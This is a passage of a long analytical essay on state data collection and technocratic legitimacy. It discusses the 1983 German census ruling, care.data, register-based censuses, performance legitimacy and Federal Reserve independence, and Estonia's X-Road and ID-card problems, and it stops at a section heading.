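Protesters also remembered Nazi rule. During the boycott Götz Aly and Karl-Heinz Roth wrote a book arguing that censuses and registers had been central to Nazi racial policy. Later historians have suggested that the census data were too out of date to matter as much as the book claimed. Frohman thinks computers did more than memories of Nazism to set off the protests. In 1972 the federal police had begun linking state police databases, and the authorities were also investigating the political loyalty of applicants for government jobs.

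The opposition reached well beyond the radical left. In a survey for the interior ministry that autumn, 45 per cent of respondents, and 31 per cent of conservative voters, disagreed that everyone should complete the form. Several opponents went to the Federal Constitutional Court, which halted the census two weeks before it was due to start.

### The judgment of 15 December 1983

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* (1983) starts from the premise that computers had enabled officials to store personal data indefinitely, retrieve them in seconds and combine them into a profile that the person concerned could not check.

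The judges then described what lawyers call a chilling effect. Someone who expects the authorities to record who attends a demonstration may decide to stay at home. This can happen even if no official misuses the record, or if no record exists, because being unsure is enough to deter people. The judges thought this would harm democracy as well as the individual, since a democracy relies on its citizens to take part. The argument is plausible but hard to test, because nobody records how many people stay away for this reason.

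The court derived a right to informational self-determination from the constitution's protection of human dignity and free personal development. Under this right, people may in principle decide how others obtain and use their personal data. The state can restrict it only for an overriding public interest, under a clear law that goes no further than necessary and includes safeguards.

The court added that no item of data is insignificant once computers can link it to others. For example, an address reveals much more in a list of a clinic's patients than in a telephone directory. The judges therefore focused more on how officials could use an answer than on how intimate the question was.

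This led to a rule called purpose limitation. When the state compels people to give data that identify them, a law must specify what the data are for, and officials may not use them for anything else or stockpile them in case they prove useful. The court relaxed the rule for statistics, because planners can't foresee every question they will need to answer, but statisticians must keep people's responses confidential and anonymize them as early as possible.

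By these standards most of the census was lawful. The court upheld the questions, the duty to answer them and the full count, because it thought voluntary samples still produced too many errors. It also required new safeguards, such as telling people their rights in writing and not sending census takers into their own neighbourhoods. The main problem was section 9, which set out what could be done with the answers.

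| Part of section 9 | What it allowed | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Municipalities could use answers to correct their population registers | Void, because it mixed statistics with administration, and register offices passed data on to other authorities |
| 2 | Statistical offices could give ministries and other bodies individual records without names | Void, because the law did not make the permitted uses clear |
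| 3 | Municipalities could obtain such records for local planning and environmental protection | Void for the same reason |
| 4 | Researchers in public service could receive records without names or addresses | Upheld, because researchers rarely need to know who somebody is |

Parliament had tried to reassure people by forbidding officials to use the register corrections against anyone. The court found this protection too weak. An official who learns from a census form that somebody is living in a flat illegally can't easily forget it.

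The judges also had a practical reason for strict confidentiality. People who don't trust the state with their answers may give false ones, so a government that shares census data too freely will eventually have worse data.

### The boycott of 1987

The government passed a new law and scheduled the census for May 1987. *Volkszählung und innere Sicherheit*, an account by the civil liberties group Humanistische Union, reports that 40 per cent of people in Dortmund did not take part in a trial run in April 1986. By April 1987 there were about 1,000 boycott groups. Some protesters refused to fill in the form, while others planned to delay or give false answers. The Green politician Petra Kelly sent her local census office 125 questions and asked for answers before she decided whether to take part.

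The police raided homes, offices and print shops, and cities fined people who held out. By the spring of 1988 most cities reported that less than 1 per cent were still boycotting. Officials could take missing details from the population registers as a last resort, so the interior minister could claim that nearly everyone had taken part.

The court's judgment seems to have satisfied many moderate opponents, since the second boycott drew support mainly from the left. But fines probably explain much of the drop from 40 per cent in Dortmund's trial. Frohman adds that local officials widely and deliberately ignored the safeguards the court had ordered.

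### care.data

In England, even some critics of the care.data scheme liked its aim. A 2012 law required family doctors to upload patients' records to a central database, where the NHS could link them with other health data for research and planning. Many patients did not know they could opt out.

NHS England spent £1 million on a leaflet for 22 million homes, or less than 5 pence per home. *The care.data consensus?* points out that the leaflet didn't contain the words "care.data" or an opt-out form. It told unhappy readers to speak to their GP practice. *Media content analysis of general practitioners’ reactions to care.data* cites surveys in which 80 per cent of 600 GPs felt they didn't know enough about the scheme, and only 23 per cent of 1,400 people remembered receiving the leaflet. The government scrapped care.data in 2016.

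One detailed analysis, cited in *Facilitating the ethical use of health data for the benefit of society*, named badly managed communication as one of the main reasons care.data failed. *The social licence for research* suggests that the problem went deeper. It argues that people who agree to take part in research usually rely on a general belief that the project is legitimate and won't expose them to harm, rather than on the details of a consent form. Complying with the law did not earn care.data that belief.

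The complaints collected in *You hoped we would sleep walk into accepting the collection* fit the second explanation better. Some people feared outside organisations would buy their records, and others said patients would stop confiding in their doctors. One person would have welcomed "the good that could come from care.data" but found the campaign patronising. A clearer leaflet would have made more people aware that they could opt out, but more of them might then have done so.

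### How a small refusal spoils the figures

A few refusals can badly distort a census if the people who refuse differ from those who answer. Suppose a city has a million residents, of whom 50,000 live in overcrowded flats. Some of these 50,000 fear their landlord or the authorities, so 20 per cent of the group refuse to answer, compared with 1 per cent of everyone else. That makes 19,500 refusals, or just under 2 per cent of the city.

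The census then finds 40,000 people in overcrowded flats among 980,500 who answered, or 4.1 per cent, when the true share is 5 per cent. If the city applies the lower figure to its whole population, it will plan for about 9,000 too few people. In general,

error = share who refuse × (rate among those who answer − rate among those who refuse)

If a quarter of people refuse, as the Dutch pilots suggested could happen, a much smaller difference between the two groups has the same effect. For example, if 4 per cent of those who answer and 8 per cent of those who refuse live in overcrowded flats, the census again reports 4 per cent when the true figure is 5 per cent.

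Counting more people doesn't help if the same kinds of people keep refusing. Statisticians can give extra weight to answers from groups that respond less, such as young men, but this works only if the young men who answer live much like those who don't. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE, 2006) warns that participation in traditional censuses is selective and that the usual corrections fall short.

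By the same formula, if 1 per cent of people refuse, their absence can shift a percentage for the whole population by at most one point. The refusals of 1987 therefore can't have ruined West Germany's national figures, though they could have distorted the figures for a small group or for a neighbourhood where many people refused. False answers may have done more harm, because officials couldn't tell which ones to discard.

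Refusal can also harm other people. City officials noted in 1988 that they would lose 3,000 marks in federal funds for every person not counted. At that rate, the imaginary city above would lose 58.5 million marks, including some for services to people in overcrowded flats. The 1987 census also found over 100,000 more people in West Berlin than the registers had shown, all of whom needed housing and public services. The sociologist Wolfgang Zapf called census answers an "informational tax" that citizens owe in return for such services. The comparison is reasonable, but unlike a tax payment, census answers can later be used to identify the person who gave them.

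Medical research faces a similar problem. More than 5 per cent of NHS patients in England have opted out of sharing their data, and the rate varies by age, sex and region, according to *Challenges in understanding inequities in help-seeking for possible cancer symptoms*. If those patients were twice as likely as others to have a disease, a study without them would understate how common it is by about 5 per cent. That error would be acceptable in most research, but might not be in a study of a small group with many opt-outs.

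### A census nobody can boycott

The Dutch solution was to stop sending out census forms. For the 2001 census, the statistics office linked the population register to tax and social security records by personal number, which it replaced with its own code to protect people's identities. It took details such as education and occupation from a survey that reached about 1 per cent of the population each year. Linder puts the cost at 3 million euros, compared with about 300 million for a traditional census. By the 2021 round, ten other European countries were also using registers, according to CBS.

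People can't boycott a register-based census, but they can stay off the registers or give false information. Linder cites an official estimate of 46,000 to 116,000 illegal residents, whom the registers do not cover. Some couples register at separate addresses to keep a benefit they would lose if they admitted to living together.

CBS calls it an "irony of history" that a personal number now makes the census possible. The protesters of 1971 objected to such a number and burned the census form. They also feared the state's records, and their worst memories were of the population register. The new method no longer uses the form but relies more on those records.

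The German judges had considered this option in 1983 and did not think that linking existing records would be any less intrusive than a census. They also said that they might have judged the census differently if a uniform personal number had let officials connect its answers to other files. A defender of the Dutch system can reply that it respects the most important part of their ruling, provided that data flow only into the statistics office and never back to the tax inspector. That is a good reply, but it depends on every later government keeping the rule. (In 2020 a Dutch court stopped a different system, which linked official records to look for welfare fraud.)

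Germany has since moved to a combination of registers and sample surveys. *Digitale Transformationen am Beispiel des Zensus*, by Goldberg and Valentiner, reports that the 2022 census passed largely without protest. This is weak evidence of consent, since people may have come to trust the process or may hardly have noticed it. A government could learn more by telling everyone how it uses their records and letting them opt out without a penalty.

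### Pooling records without asking

The United States has returned to the idea of linking federal files, this time for more than research. In Executive Order 14243, signed on 20 March 2025, President Trump told agencies to share and consolidate unclassified records to find waste and fraud. He also sought data from state programmes that receive federal money.

Courts have disagreed about how far such sharing can go. In April 2025 a federal judge in Maryland restricted access to Social Security records by a team from the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body, because the government had not shown why the team needed so much personal information. On 6 June the Supreme Court let the team see the records while the case continued. In January 2026 government lawyers told the Maryland court that members of the team had shared data through an outside server that the Social Security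 Administration had not approved. Gallagher had listed misuse by people working with the data as one of his five main worries about the National Data Center.

Tax records raised a similar dispute. In May 2025 a judge in Washington refused to block an agreement under which the tax agency could give immigration authorities the addresses of people they were looking for. In November another judge there halted the sharing because the agency, which had already handed over about 47,000 addresses, had probably broken the law on taxpayer confidentiality. Immigrants can't withdraw the returns they have already filed, but those who fear deportation have a reason not to file the next one. If they stopped filing, the government would lose both their taxes and their information.

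Britain's government announced a national digital identity scheme in September 2025 and said workers would have to use it to prove their right to work. Almost 3 million people signed a petition against it on Parliament's website. In January 2026 ministers dropped that requirement and said workers could use other documents, such as a passport, for a digital check.

A digital ID could reveal less than a passport, for instance by confirming that someone is over 18 without giving a name or date of birth. But each check may leave a record of where and when it happened. Under the German court's test, the law would have to state who may use those records and for what purpose. People would also trust the scheme more easily if they could see who had looked at their data, as Estonians can.

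## Can good results replace consent?

Governments that can't get people's agreement in advance sometimes hope to earn it later. If waits get shorter and wages rise, people may stop caring who made the decisions. Political scientists call this performance legitimacy, which means people accept a government because of its results rather than how it came to power or makes decisions. Whether it lasts matters especially to technocrats, since competence is most of what they offer.

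### Results and rules

The American sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset distinguished a political system's effectiveness from its legitimacy, which he defined in a 1959 article as its capacity to maintain the belief that its institutions are "the most appropriate or proper ones for the society". He argued that the Depression hit the United States as hard as Germany, but democracy survived only where most people already thought the system legitimate. A 2019 blog post on the article, *Some Social Requisites of Democracy*, points out that effectiveness in Lipset's account helps a government stay in power without legitimacy but doesn't create it. Lipset later gave results a bigger role, arguing in *The Social Requisites of Democracy Revisited* that new democracies need efficacy above all, especially in the economy, to become legitimate.

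The political scientist David Easton made a similar distinction between two kinds of support. Specific support depends on what the authorities have delivered, while diffuse support is more durable. *Political Support*, a set of lecture slides on Easton's work, calls diffuse support a "reservoir". Someone furious about potholes may still think the council has a right to collect taxes. But results do affect diffuse support. For *Dynamics of Political Support-Alienation*, researchers surveyed the same West Germans twice between 1974 and 1976 and found no evidence that people form a view of the political system when young and then keep it however the system performs.

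Fritz Scharpf, a German political scientist, distinguishes input legitimacy, which comes from citizens' say in decisions, from output legitimacy, which comes from solving their problems. He adds that legitimacy concerns whether people can be persuaded to comply, so it is not a fixed property of a government or a policy. A government needs far more legitimacy to cut pensions than to publish a train timetable.

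Some colleagues accused Scharpf of falsifying the democratic principle by giving results the same weight as participation. Scharpf answered that he would now give results priority, because governments exist to solve problems that individuals, voluntary cooperation and markets can't. This is a good argument for having a government, but a weaker one for letting experts run it, because people disagree about which problems matter most. The figures for Forrester's model city improved when poor tenants moved away, but those tenants might not have considered this a good result.

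### Getting used to success

People also get used to good results. Suppose half the population supports a government and expects the economy to grow by 2 per cent a year. Each year support changes by one point for every percentage point by which growth differs from expectations:

change in support = actual growth − expected growth

People then move their expectations halfway towards the growth they have just seen. In the table, five years of boom are followed by a recession and then a modest recovery.

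| Year | Growth (%) | Expected growth (%) | Change in support | Support (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2.0 | +6.0 | 56.0 |
| 2 | 8 | 5.0 | +3.0 | 59.0 |
| 3 | 8 | 6.5 | +1.5 | 60.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 7.3 | +0.8 | 61.3 |
| 5 | 8 | 7.6 | +0.4 | 61.6 |
| 6 | −5 | 7.8 | −12.8 | 48.8 |
| 7 | 4 | 1.4 | +2.6 | 51.4 |

Support rises 11.6 points over the five-year boom, then falls 12.8 points in the one-year recession. It ends year 6 lower than it started, although the economy is about 40 per cent larger. A longer boom would hardly have helped, because growth of 8 per cent can never raise support by more than 12 points in total. Even if growth had only slowed to 4 per cent for good, instead of turning negative, support would gradually have fallen by about 7.6 points.

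This fragility depends on how fast expectations adjust. If people adjust them only a tenth of the way each year, perhaps because they remember being very poor, the same boom adds about 25 points and the recession removes only 9. In the model, the danger also passes soon, because by year 7 people expect so little that modest growth wins some of them back. A regime that can get through one bad year may therefore be safe.

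In a democracy, voters can vote out the party in office and keep the constitution. The American political scientist Samuel Huntington argued in *The Third Wave* (1991) that authoritarian regimes lack this outlet for discontent, because people don't distinguish the rulers from the system. He added that success also undermines these regimes, because a junta that seizes power to defeat guerrillas or stop inflation loses its reason to rule once it has done so.

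### What droughts reveal

Testing whether recessions bring down regimes is hard because political trouble also causes recessions. In *Rain and the Democratic Window of Opportunity*, Brückner and Ciccone (2011) addressed this problem by using rainfall, which no government controls. Their data come from sub-Saharan Africa, and an earlier version of the paper covers 41 countries from 1980 to 2004. They estimated how much a dry year lowers national income, and then how much that drop in income changes the chance that an autocracy becomes a democracy.

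A temporary 1 per cent fall in income raised that chance by 1.3 percentage points, compared with an average of 3.6 per cent a year, so a 3 per cent fall would roughly double it. Rain might also affect politics directly, for example if floods kept protesters at home. But in countries with small farming sectors, rainfall had no significant effect on income or democracy, which suggests that rain affected democracy mainly through income.

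The estimates rest on only about 25 transitions to democracy (an average of 3.6 per cent over 700 yearly observations). The Barcelona School of Economics reports that the researchers found no evidence that recessions turn democracies into autocracies. Lipset and Huntington would expect this result, but the data contain only about 14 such changes, so the study could easily have missed an effect.

The study also doesn't show that people stopped believing in their rulers. Brückner and Ciccone favour a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which people with lower incomes have less to lose by protesting, and rulers make concessions while the pressure lasts. A farmer has little reason to blame the president for a lack of rain, though some Africans may have taken a recession as a sign of incompetence. If the theory is right, even a perfectly competent technocracy would be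 in danger when incomes fell.

### Indonesia, 1998

General Suharto took power in Indonesia in 1966, after the army and its allies had killed hundreds of thousands of suspected communists. He put a group of economists, several of them trained at Berkeley, in charge of economic policy. The economy grew by about 7 per cent a year for three decades, and the official poverty rate fell from around 60 per cent in 1970 to 11 per cent in 1996. In 1983 the national assembly named him the Father of Development.

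The Asian financial crisis reached Indonesia in the summer of 1997. By January 1998 the currency had lost more than 80 per cent of its value, and the economy shrank by 13 per cent that year. In March the assembly re-elected Suharto unopposed. On 4 May his government sharply raised fuel prices, and on 12 May security forces shot dead four student protesters in Jakarta. More than 1,000 people died in the riots that followed. Students occupied the parliament building, and 14 ministers refused to serve in a new cabinet. Suharto resigned on 21 May, although income per person was still roughly three times what it had been when he took over.

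This looks like the model's year 6, but events in neighbouring countries complicate the comparison. The crisis also caused deep recessions in Thailand and South Korea. Thailand's prime minister resigned and parliament chose another, and South Koreans elected an opposition leader as president. Both countries remained democracies. In Malaysia, Mahathir Mohamad restricted the movement of capital and dismissed his deputy, who went to prison. Mahathir stayed in office for another five years. Indonesia had no peaceful way to replace Suharto, but it also had the worst recession of the four, so it is unclear from this comparison which mattered more.

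### Brazil after the boom

Brazil's generals, who seized power in 1964, lost control much more slowly. Between 1968 and 1973 the economy grew by about 11 per cent a year under the finance minister Antônio Delfim Netto, an economics professor. These were also the years of the worst repression. In November 1974, with inflation rising after the oil shock, the only legal opposition party won 16 of the 22 Senate seats at stake.

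The economy grew by about 8 per cent that year, so a recession can't explain the result. Slower growth after an exceptional boom might explain it, which would be consistent with the model, and so might Huntington's point. By then the army had destroyed the guerrilla groups it had used to justify its rule, and the new president, General Ernesto Geisel, was already promising a gradual relaxation.

The military nevertheless stayed in power for another decade. In 1977 Geisel closed Congress for two weeks and changed the electoral rules to protect his majority. The government also borrowed to keep the economy growing, and foreign debt rose from about 13 billion dollars in 1973 to more than 90 billion ten years later. When the loans stopped, the economy shrank, and in 1984 huge crowds demanded a direct presidential election. Congress narrowly failed to approve one, but in January 1985 an electoral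 college chose the opposition's candidate.

Brazil's dictatorship lasted more than eleven years after its economic boom ended, which suggests that bad results don't reliably topple dictators. Its experience also suggests a slower danger, because a government that needs growth to justify itself has a strong reason to pursue growth now and defer the costs.

### Regimes that last

Some governments that base their claim to rule on results have lasted for decades. Singapore's People's Action Party has won every general election since 1959, against real but disadvantaged opponents, and has stayed in office through several recessions. China's Communist Party has kept power while annual growth slowed from about 10 per cent to about 5.

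Such governments usually have other means of support. Police can break up protests until the bad year is over. Censors can hide bad results. In the model, however, a government that overstates growth by a third every year raises expectations as much as it raises the figures, so the exaggeration helps in a recession only if it is larger than usual. A ruling party also gives ambitious people a reason to stay loyal. The political scientist Barbara Geddes found in 1999 that military regimes had lasted about nine years on average, and single-party regimes more than twenty.

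A regime can even survive without good results. Zimbabwe's economy shrank by almost half between 1999 and 2008, yet Robert Mugabe remained president until 2017. An authoritarian government's long survival is therefore weak evidence that its people accept it. Election does not guarantee survival either, as the fall of Allende showed.

Surveys are a more direct measure, but people may hide their opinions. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Steven Schick tested this in China with a list experiment, which asks people how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones. Researchers add a sensitive statement to the list for half the respondents and compare the two groups' averages. About 90 per cent of respondents expressed support for the Communist Party when asked directly, but the list experiment gave an estimate of between 50 and 70 per cent. That is still a majority, so repression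 is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Growth may have won many of these people over, but so may nationalism or propaganda.

### Fair treatment

In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the American psychologist Tom Tyler found that people's view of the authorities depended more on whether they felt fairly treated than on whether they got the outcome they wanted. He surveyed 1,575 people in Chicago about their dealings with the police and courts, and 804 of them again a year later. Those who thought the authorities legitimate reported breaking everyday laws less often, even after Tyler allowed for how likely they thought they were to get caught.

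Tyler's respondents reported their own behaviour, and people who already obey the law may simply think better of the police. Experiments have had mixed results. In Queensland, Australia, officers at randomly selected roadside breath-testing operations followed a script that explained the test and invited questions, and drivers came away with a better opinion of the police. In a similar trial in Scotland, drivers were if anything less satisfied. Fair procedure probably does affect compliance, but it takes more than reading out a polite script. The West German census of 1987 also suggests that procedure matters, since new safeguards seem to have won over many moderate opponents even though the state still wanted much the same facts.

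### Italy's cabinet of experts

Technocrats can also govern in a democracy for a while. In November 2011 investors were demanding more than 7 per cent interest to lend to Italy for ten years, and Prime Minister Silvio Berlusconi resigned. The president asked Mario Monti, an economist and former European commissioner, to form a government. Monti's cabinet contained no party politicians, but parliament consented to it, with the lower house voting 556 to 61 in favour.

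The cabinet quickly raised the retirement age and brought back a property tax on main homes. By the end of 2012 the interest rate on government bonds had fallen to about 4.5 per cent, partly because the president of the European Central Bank had promised in July to do "whatever it takes" to save the euro. Meanwhile the economy shrank by about 3 per cent, which most Italians noticed more than the lower bond rate.

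Polls initially put Monti's approval above 70 per cent, but it roughly halved within months. Berlusconi's party withdrew its support in December 2012, and Monti resigned, staying on as caretaker until April 2013. In the February 2013 election, his coalition won about 10 per cent of the vote. The Five Star Movement, a new party that attacked the whole political class, won about 25 per cent.

Parliament had brought Monti in to deal with an emergency, and the emergency eased, so it would be unfair to call the experiment a plain failure. But his cabinet had to decide who should bear the cost, through pensions and taxes, and expertise couldn't settle that. The parties that voted for the measures could also later blame him for them.

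### Why central banks lasted

Central banks have been a much more durable form of technocracy. The case for their independence is that a government gains from making loans cheap before an election, while most of the inflation arrives after the vote. Businesses and unions that expect this raise prices and wages in advance, so the country gets the inflation without much extra growth. Officials with long terms and a duty to keep prices stable have less reason to lower interest rates for an election.

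In 1993 the economists Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found that industrial countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no worse growth. Adam Posen, another economist, objected that the banks' independence may not be what lowered inflation, because powerful opponents of inflation, particularly in finance, may bring about both independent banks and stable prices.

Independent agencies usually have a narrow job. When Britain's government let the Bank of England set interest rates in 1997, ministers kept the power to choose the inflation target, and the law allows them to overrule the bank in an extreme emergency. Parliament can also repeal the arrangement. Moravcsik and Sangiovanni's *On Democracy and “Public Interest” in the EU* cites Scharpf's observation that all advanced democracies delegate some decisions this way, including those on central banking and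 criminal prosecution. Elected politicians have therefore agreed to the procedure, though not necessarily to each decision.

The euro is different, because no single country's parliament can change the European Central Bank's mandate. Scharpf had a high regard for results, but in a 2012 paper he described the euro crisis as a failure of output legitimacy. Voters in the countries worst affected could replace their governments but could not change monetary policy.

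### The Federal Reserve under pressure

Events in the United States have been testing how secure a central bank's independence is. President Trump wanted much lower interest rates than the Federal Reserve would set. On 25 August 2025 he told Lisa Cook, one of its seven governors, that he was removing her over allegations, which she denies, that she committed mortgage fraud before taking office. The law lets a president remove a governor only "for cause". Cook sued, and lower courts kept her in her job. The Justice Department also opened a criminal investigation of the chairman, Jerome Powell, which ended in late April 2026 with Powell still on the board.

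On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, could stay in office while her case continued. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that the president had not given her the notice and hearing the law requires. The majority also upheld the governors' protection from being fired without cause, relying partly on the independence of the first national banks. On the same day, the court let presidents fire the heads of most other independent agencies at will, including those that deal with labour relations and product safety (Sherman, *Supreme Court says Fed’s Cook can keep her job for now*, 2026). It removed these agencies' protection on constitutional grounds, regardless of how well they did their work.

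The Federal Reserve could hardly have relied on its results for protection. Its *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026) acknowledges that inflation has been above the 2 per cent goal for close to six years. The bank was protected mainly by procedural safeguards (fixed terms, a statute and judges willing to enforce it), which held by one vote.

Choosing a new chairman didn't give Trump the policy he wanted either. Kevin Warsh replaced Powell in May 2026, and Trump said he would not have picked him unless he was confident Warsh would lower rates. The bank raised them in September. Reuters' *Warsh says politics played no role in Fed's rate decision* (2026) attributes Warsh's hard line to persistent inflation and to market doubts about his independence. If investors suspect an appointee of taking orders, he has a reason to prove them wrong, because lenders charge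 higher interest when they expect inflation. In October the bank held its rate at 3.75 to 4 per cent, though Cook and one other member wanted another rise.

The court had left Trump free to try again with proper notice. In October he set up a committee to investigate Cook, according to PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026). Its three members are his top economic adviser, his choice for labour secretary and an official he appointed to lead another agency. Cook's lawyers said on 17 November that she would not attend its hearing, by then scheduled for December, and called the committee a façade for a decision already made, ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) reports.

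If Trump replaces Cook, his appointees could form a majority of the seven governors. They would still need other votes to set interest rates, because five presidents of regional reserve banks also vote on them. The governors do, however, have a say in who holds those posts. The Supreme Court has not decided whether the allegations against Cook, if true, would amount to cause. If courts accept a weak reason, later presidents could use the same method against any governor whose votes they dislike.

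## Why has Estonia's digital state lasted?

Estonia's X-Road, in use since 2001, has had a less eventful history than the Federal Reserve, partly because its role is more limited. It transfers records between government databases, and the officials who requested the records make the decisions.

### One query, step by step

Suppose Mari applies for a benefit that depends on her income, and the benefits office has to check what she earned. X-Road's technical documentation describes how such a message travels, and the whole exchange goes roughly like this:

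1. An official logs in to the benefits office's own software with an identity card and a PIN. That software decides whether this official may open Mari's case.
2. The software sends a request with Mari's personal code to the office's security server, a gateway that each member organisation owns or shares.
3. The security server signs the request with the office's digital key and opens an encrypted connection to the tax board's server. Each server checks that the other belongs to a registered member with a valid certificate.
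4. The tax board's server verifies the signature and checks whether the board lets this office ask this particular question. The office might have permission to see annual income, for example, but not the whole tax return.
5. The tax board's database returns the figure, and the board's server signs the reply and sends it back.
6. Both servers log the messages, and an outside service time-stamps the new entries, by default once a minute. If anyone alters a message later, the signature no longer matches.

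The income figure goes straight from one organisation to the other. Only the members' identities are stored centrally, according to *Standalone Security Server* by NIIS, the institute that Estonia and Finland founded to develop the software, so there is no central copy of everyone's records to steal. The benefits office does keep a copy of the figure in Mari's file, and Estonia stores backups of its most important registers in Luxembourg in case of a disaster or an invasion. The system also has a few shared parts, such as the central list of members, and NIIS's *Resisting Failure* acknowledges that these affect every server's availability.

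A signature proves which organisation made a request, but not that it had a good reason. The logs don't prove that either. According to NIIS's *X-Road Logs Explained*, no outside party can read them, an administrator has to check them by hand, and an organisation can choose not to log message contents. The logs are useful evidence in a dispute, but somebody has to suspect a problem first.

### The card, the law and the banks

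X-Road would be of little use if the two databases identified Mari differently. Every Estonian resident has an eleven-digit personal code, which state registers, banks and pharmacies all use. In *Built for Delegation* (2026), Luukas Ilves, a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, compares the code to an address. The code isn't secret, and knowing Mari's doesn't let anyone act as her. West Germany's constitutional judges had been wary of this kind of uniform number.

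To prove their identity online, Estonians need their identity card or an equivalent on their phone. The card, which Estonia introduced in 2002, has one key for logging in and another for signing documents. The government made it compulsory, so most adults soon had one whether or not they planned to use the chip.

Few people used Estonia's digital ID card at first, and the banks helped bring in the early users. When the tax board began accepting returns online in 2000, the card did not exist yet, so people logged in through their bank. Two banks and two telephone companies then founded the firm that issued the card's certificates. Later the banks lowered the limit on transfers made with printed codes, which gave customers a reason to buy a card reader.

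Estonian law also helped the digital state last. It forbids agencies to set up separate databases to collect the same data, so an office that needs a resident's address has to get it from the population register. Under this "once-only" rule, the state asks people for a fact once and then reuses it. The rule gives agencies a strong reason to connect to X-Road, the state's data exchange system, because they can't use their own forms to collect the same data again.

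Practice doesn't always match the rule. According to a government memorandum by Sepp, Aas and colleagues (2026), *Avaliku teabe seaduse ja teiste seaduste muutmise seaduse eelnõu seletuskiri*, agencies often submit their database documentation late or not at all and fail to register changes. An official who doesn't know that another agency already holds a piece of information will probably ask for it again.

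### Who has looked at my data?

Since 2017, Estonians have been able to log in to the state portal and see which agencies have looked at their records. The service is far from complete, although its official page, the Estonian Information System Authority's *Data tracker*, promises a "complete overview". Daily Baltic's *Estonia moves to expand data tracker to 300 databases* (2026) reports that agencies join voluntarily and that the tracker covers 22 databases. That is about 7 per cent of the roughly 300 that a new bill would include.

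The records she does see lack detail. The University of Tartu's *Tracking personal data usage in Estonian information systems*, an outline for a student research project, notes, for example, that the tracker doesn't show exactly which data an agency requested, whether a person or a computer made the request, or why. The bill, which the government approved in November 2026, would make joining compulsory and is meant to show people who used their data, when and for what purpose. Agencies could still claim exceptions if they justified them, and people under surveillance would learn of it only after the proceedings had ended.

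Even with this partial view, people have found problems. ERR News' *State systems illegally passing around personal data on massive scale* describes people who hadn't had an appointment for some time but found that doctors had apparently opened their records. The cause was software that automatically made broader queries than the law allowed.

The most serious recent abuse seems to have broken none of X-Road's technical rules. In January 2024 Estonia opened a new register through which agencies could query banks automatically. Every agency with access to the older systems got access to the new one without a fresh decision, as ERR News' *Justice chancellor* explains. The Financial Intelligence Unit, which looks for money laundering, then obtained around 2,000 full bank statements, although the law entitled it only to basic facts about accounts, according to Via Baltica's *Estonia*. The servers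 could confirm that the requests came from the unit, but not that it had the right to make them.

The Chancellor of Justice, an independent official who checks whether the state respects the constitution, made the practice public in 2025, and the justice minister cut off the unit's access that summer. Parliament did not pass rules for restoring it until October 2026. Daily Baltic's *Parliament approves rules for financial intelligence unit to regain bank-data access* (2026) also reports that the finance minister thought the long interruption disproportionate. That month the justice ministry also shut the police and the security service out of the register because they had missed a deadline to connect to the tracker, according to Daily Baltic's *Estonia suspends police agencies’ access to enforcement register* (2026).

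So an official with the independence to object and a minister willing to act stopped the abuse. X-Road had made the abuse easy, but it also made the punishment easy, because a ministry can close one connection without disturbing the others. Still, the unit had been making such queries for many months before anyone stopped it. Liberties (2026), a network of civil liberties groups, sees a wider pattern in which the state introduced new surveillance tools before parliament had clearly defined their limits.

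### Attacks, a broken card and leaks

In April 2007 the government moved a Soviet war memorial out of the centre of Tallinn. Attackers then flooded the websites of parliament, ministries, newspapers and banks with traffic for about three weeks. Some sites went down, and network operators blocked much of the traffic from abroad. The attacks were a fairly mild test of X-Road, because they disrupted access to public websites but did not break into the registers behind them.

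The 2017 flaw was more dangerous because it affected the identity card. On 30 August, researchers told the authorities that the chips in many cards produced weak keys. The Register's *Kurat võtku! Estonia identifies security risk in almost 750,000 ID cards* (2017) gives the first public count of almost 750,000 cards. Later official figures are closer to 800,000, equal to more than half the population.

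Each of these keys depended on two huge secret prime numbers. Their product can be public because finding the primes from it should take too long to be practical. The faulty chips picked primes of a special form, so an attacker had far fewer to search. The researchers estimated that breaking one key of this length would take at most about $40,000 of rented computing time. A foreign spy might pay that to impersonate a minister, but breaking 750,000 keys could have cost $30 billion.

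The government let internet voting go ahead in the October local elections. On 3 November it suspended the certificates of 760,000 cards, which stopped them from working online until their owners updated them. The chips also contained software for a different type of key, so owners could switch to it from a home computer without getting a new card. Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017) reports that 327,000 people had done so a month later, which is 43 per cent of the suspended cards. Documents that people had already signed remained valid, because their time-stamps showed that the signatures came before news of the flaw, as Cybernetica's *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case* points out. (Cybernetica is an Estonian technology company.)

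Estonia recovered well, but the episode also shows how much depended on one card and one foreign chip maker. The Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) says that nearly 5,000 public and private services relied on the card and that paper was no longer an acceptable substitute for most of them. Only 160,000 people used the phone-based alternative. The authority also admits that the warning should have come from the manufacturer or through international channels, and that both failed.

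The card had other faults. Postimees' *New ID-card fault could have been intentional* reports that the manufacturer had generated the secret keys of more than 70,000 cards outside the chip, so someone could in principle have kept a copy. The manufacturer denied wrongdoing. Arnis Paršovs, a researcher at the University of Tartu, had alerted the authorities to these cards. His peer-reviewed study, *Estonian Electronic Identity Card* (Parsovs, 2020), describes a separate manufacturing flaw that in one case allowed the full recovery of a private key. Estonia has been lucky that outsiders examine its cards this closely, though it also helped that officials listened.

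Keeping databases separate limits what a thief can take at once, but it doesn't prevent leaks. In 2021 an attacker downloaded about 286,000 identity photographs from a government database. In 2024 criminals copied the details of about 700,000 members of a pharmacy chain's loyalty scheme from a private database that X-Road's rules did not protect.

Estonia's digital state has survived changes of government. Eight prime ministers from four parties held office between 2001 and mid-2026, and none tried to close X-Road. The nationalist party EKRE has long attacked internet voting, which relies on the same ID cards as other digital services, but did not abolish it while in government from 2019 to 2021.

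### Was it just a small country with a clean slate?

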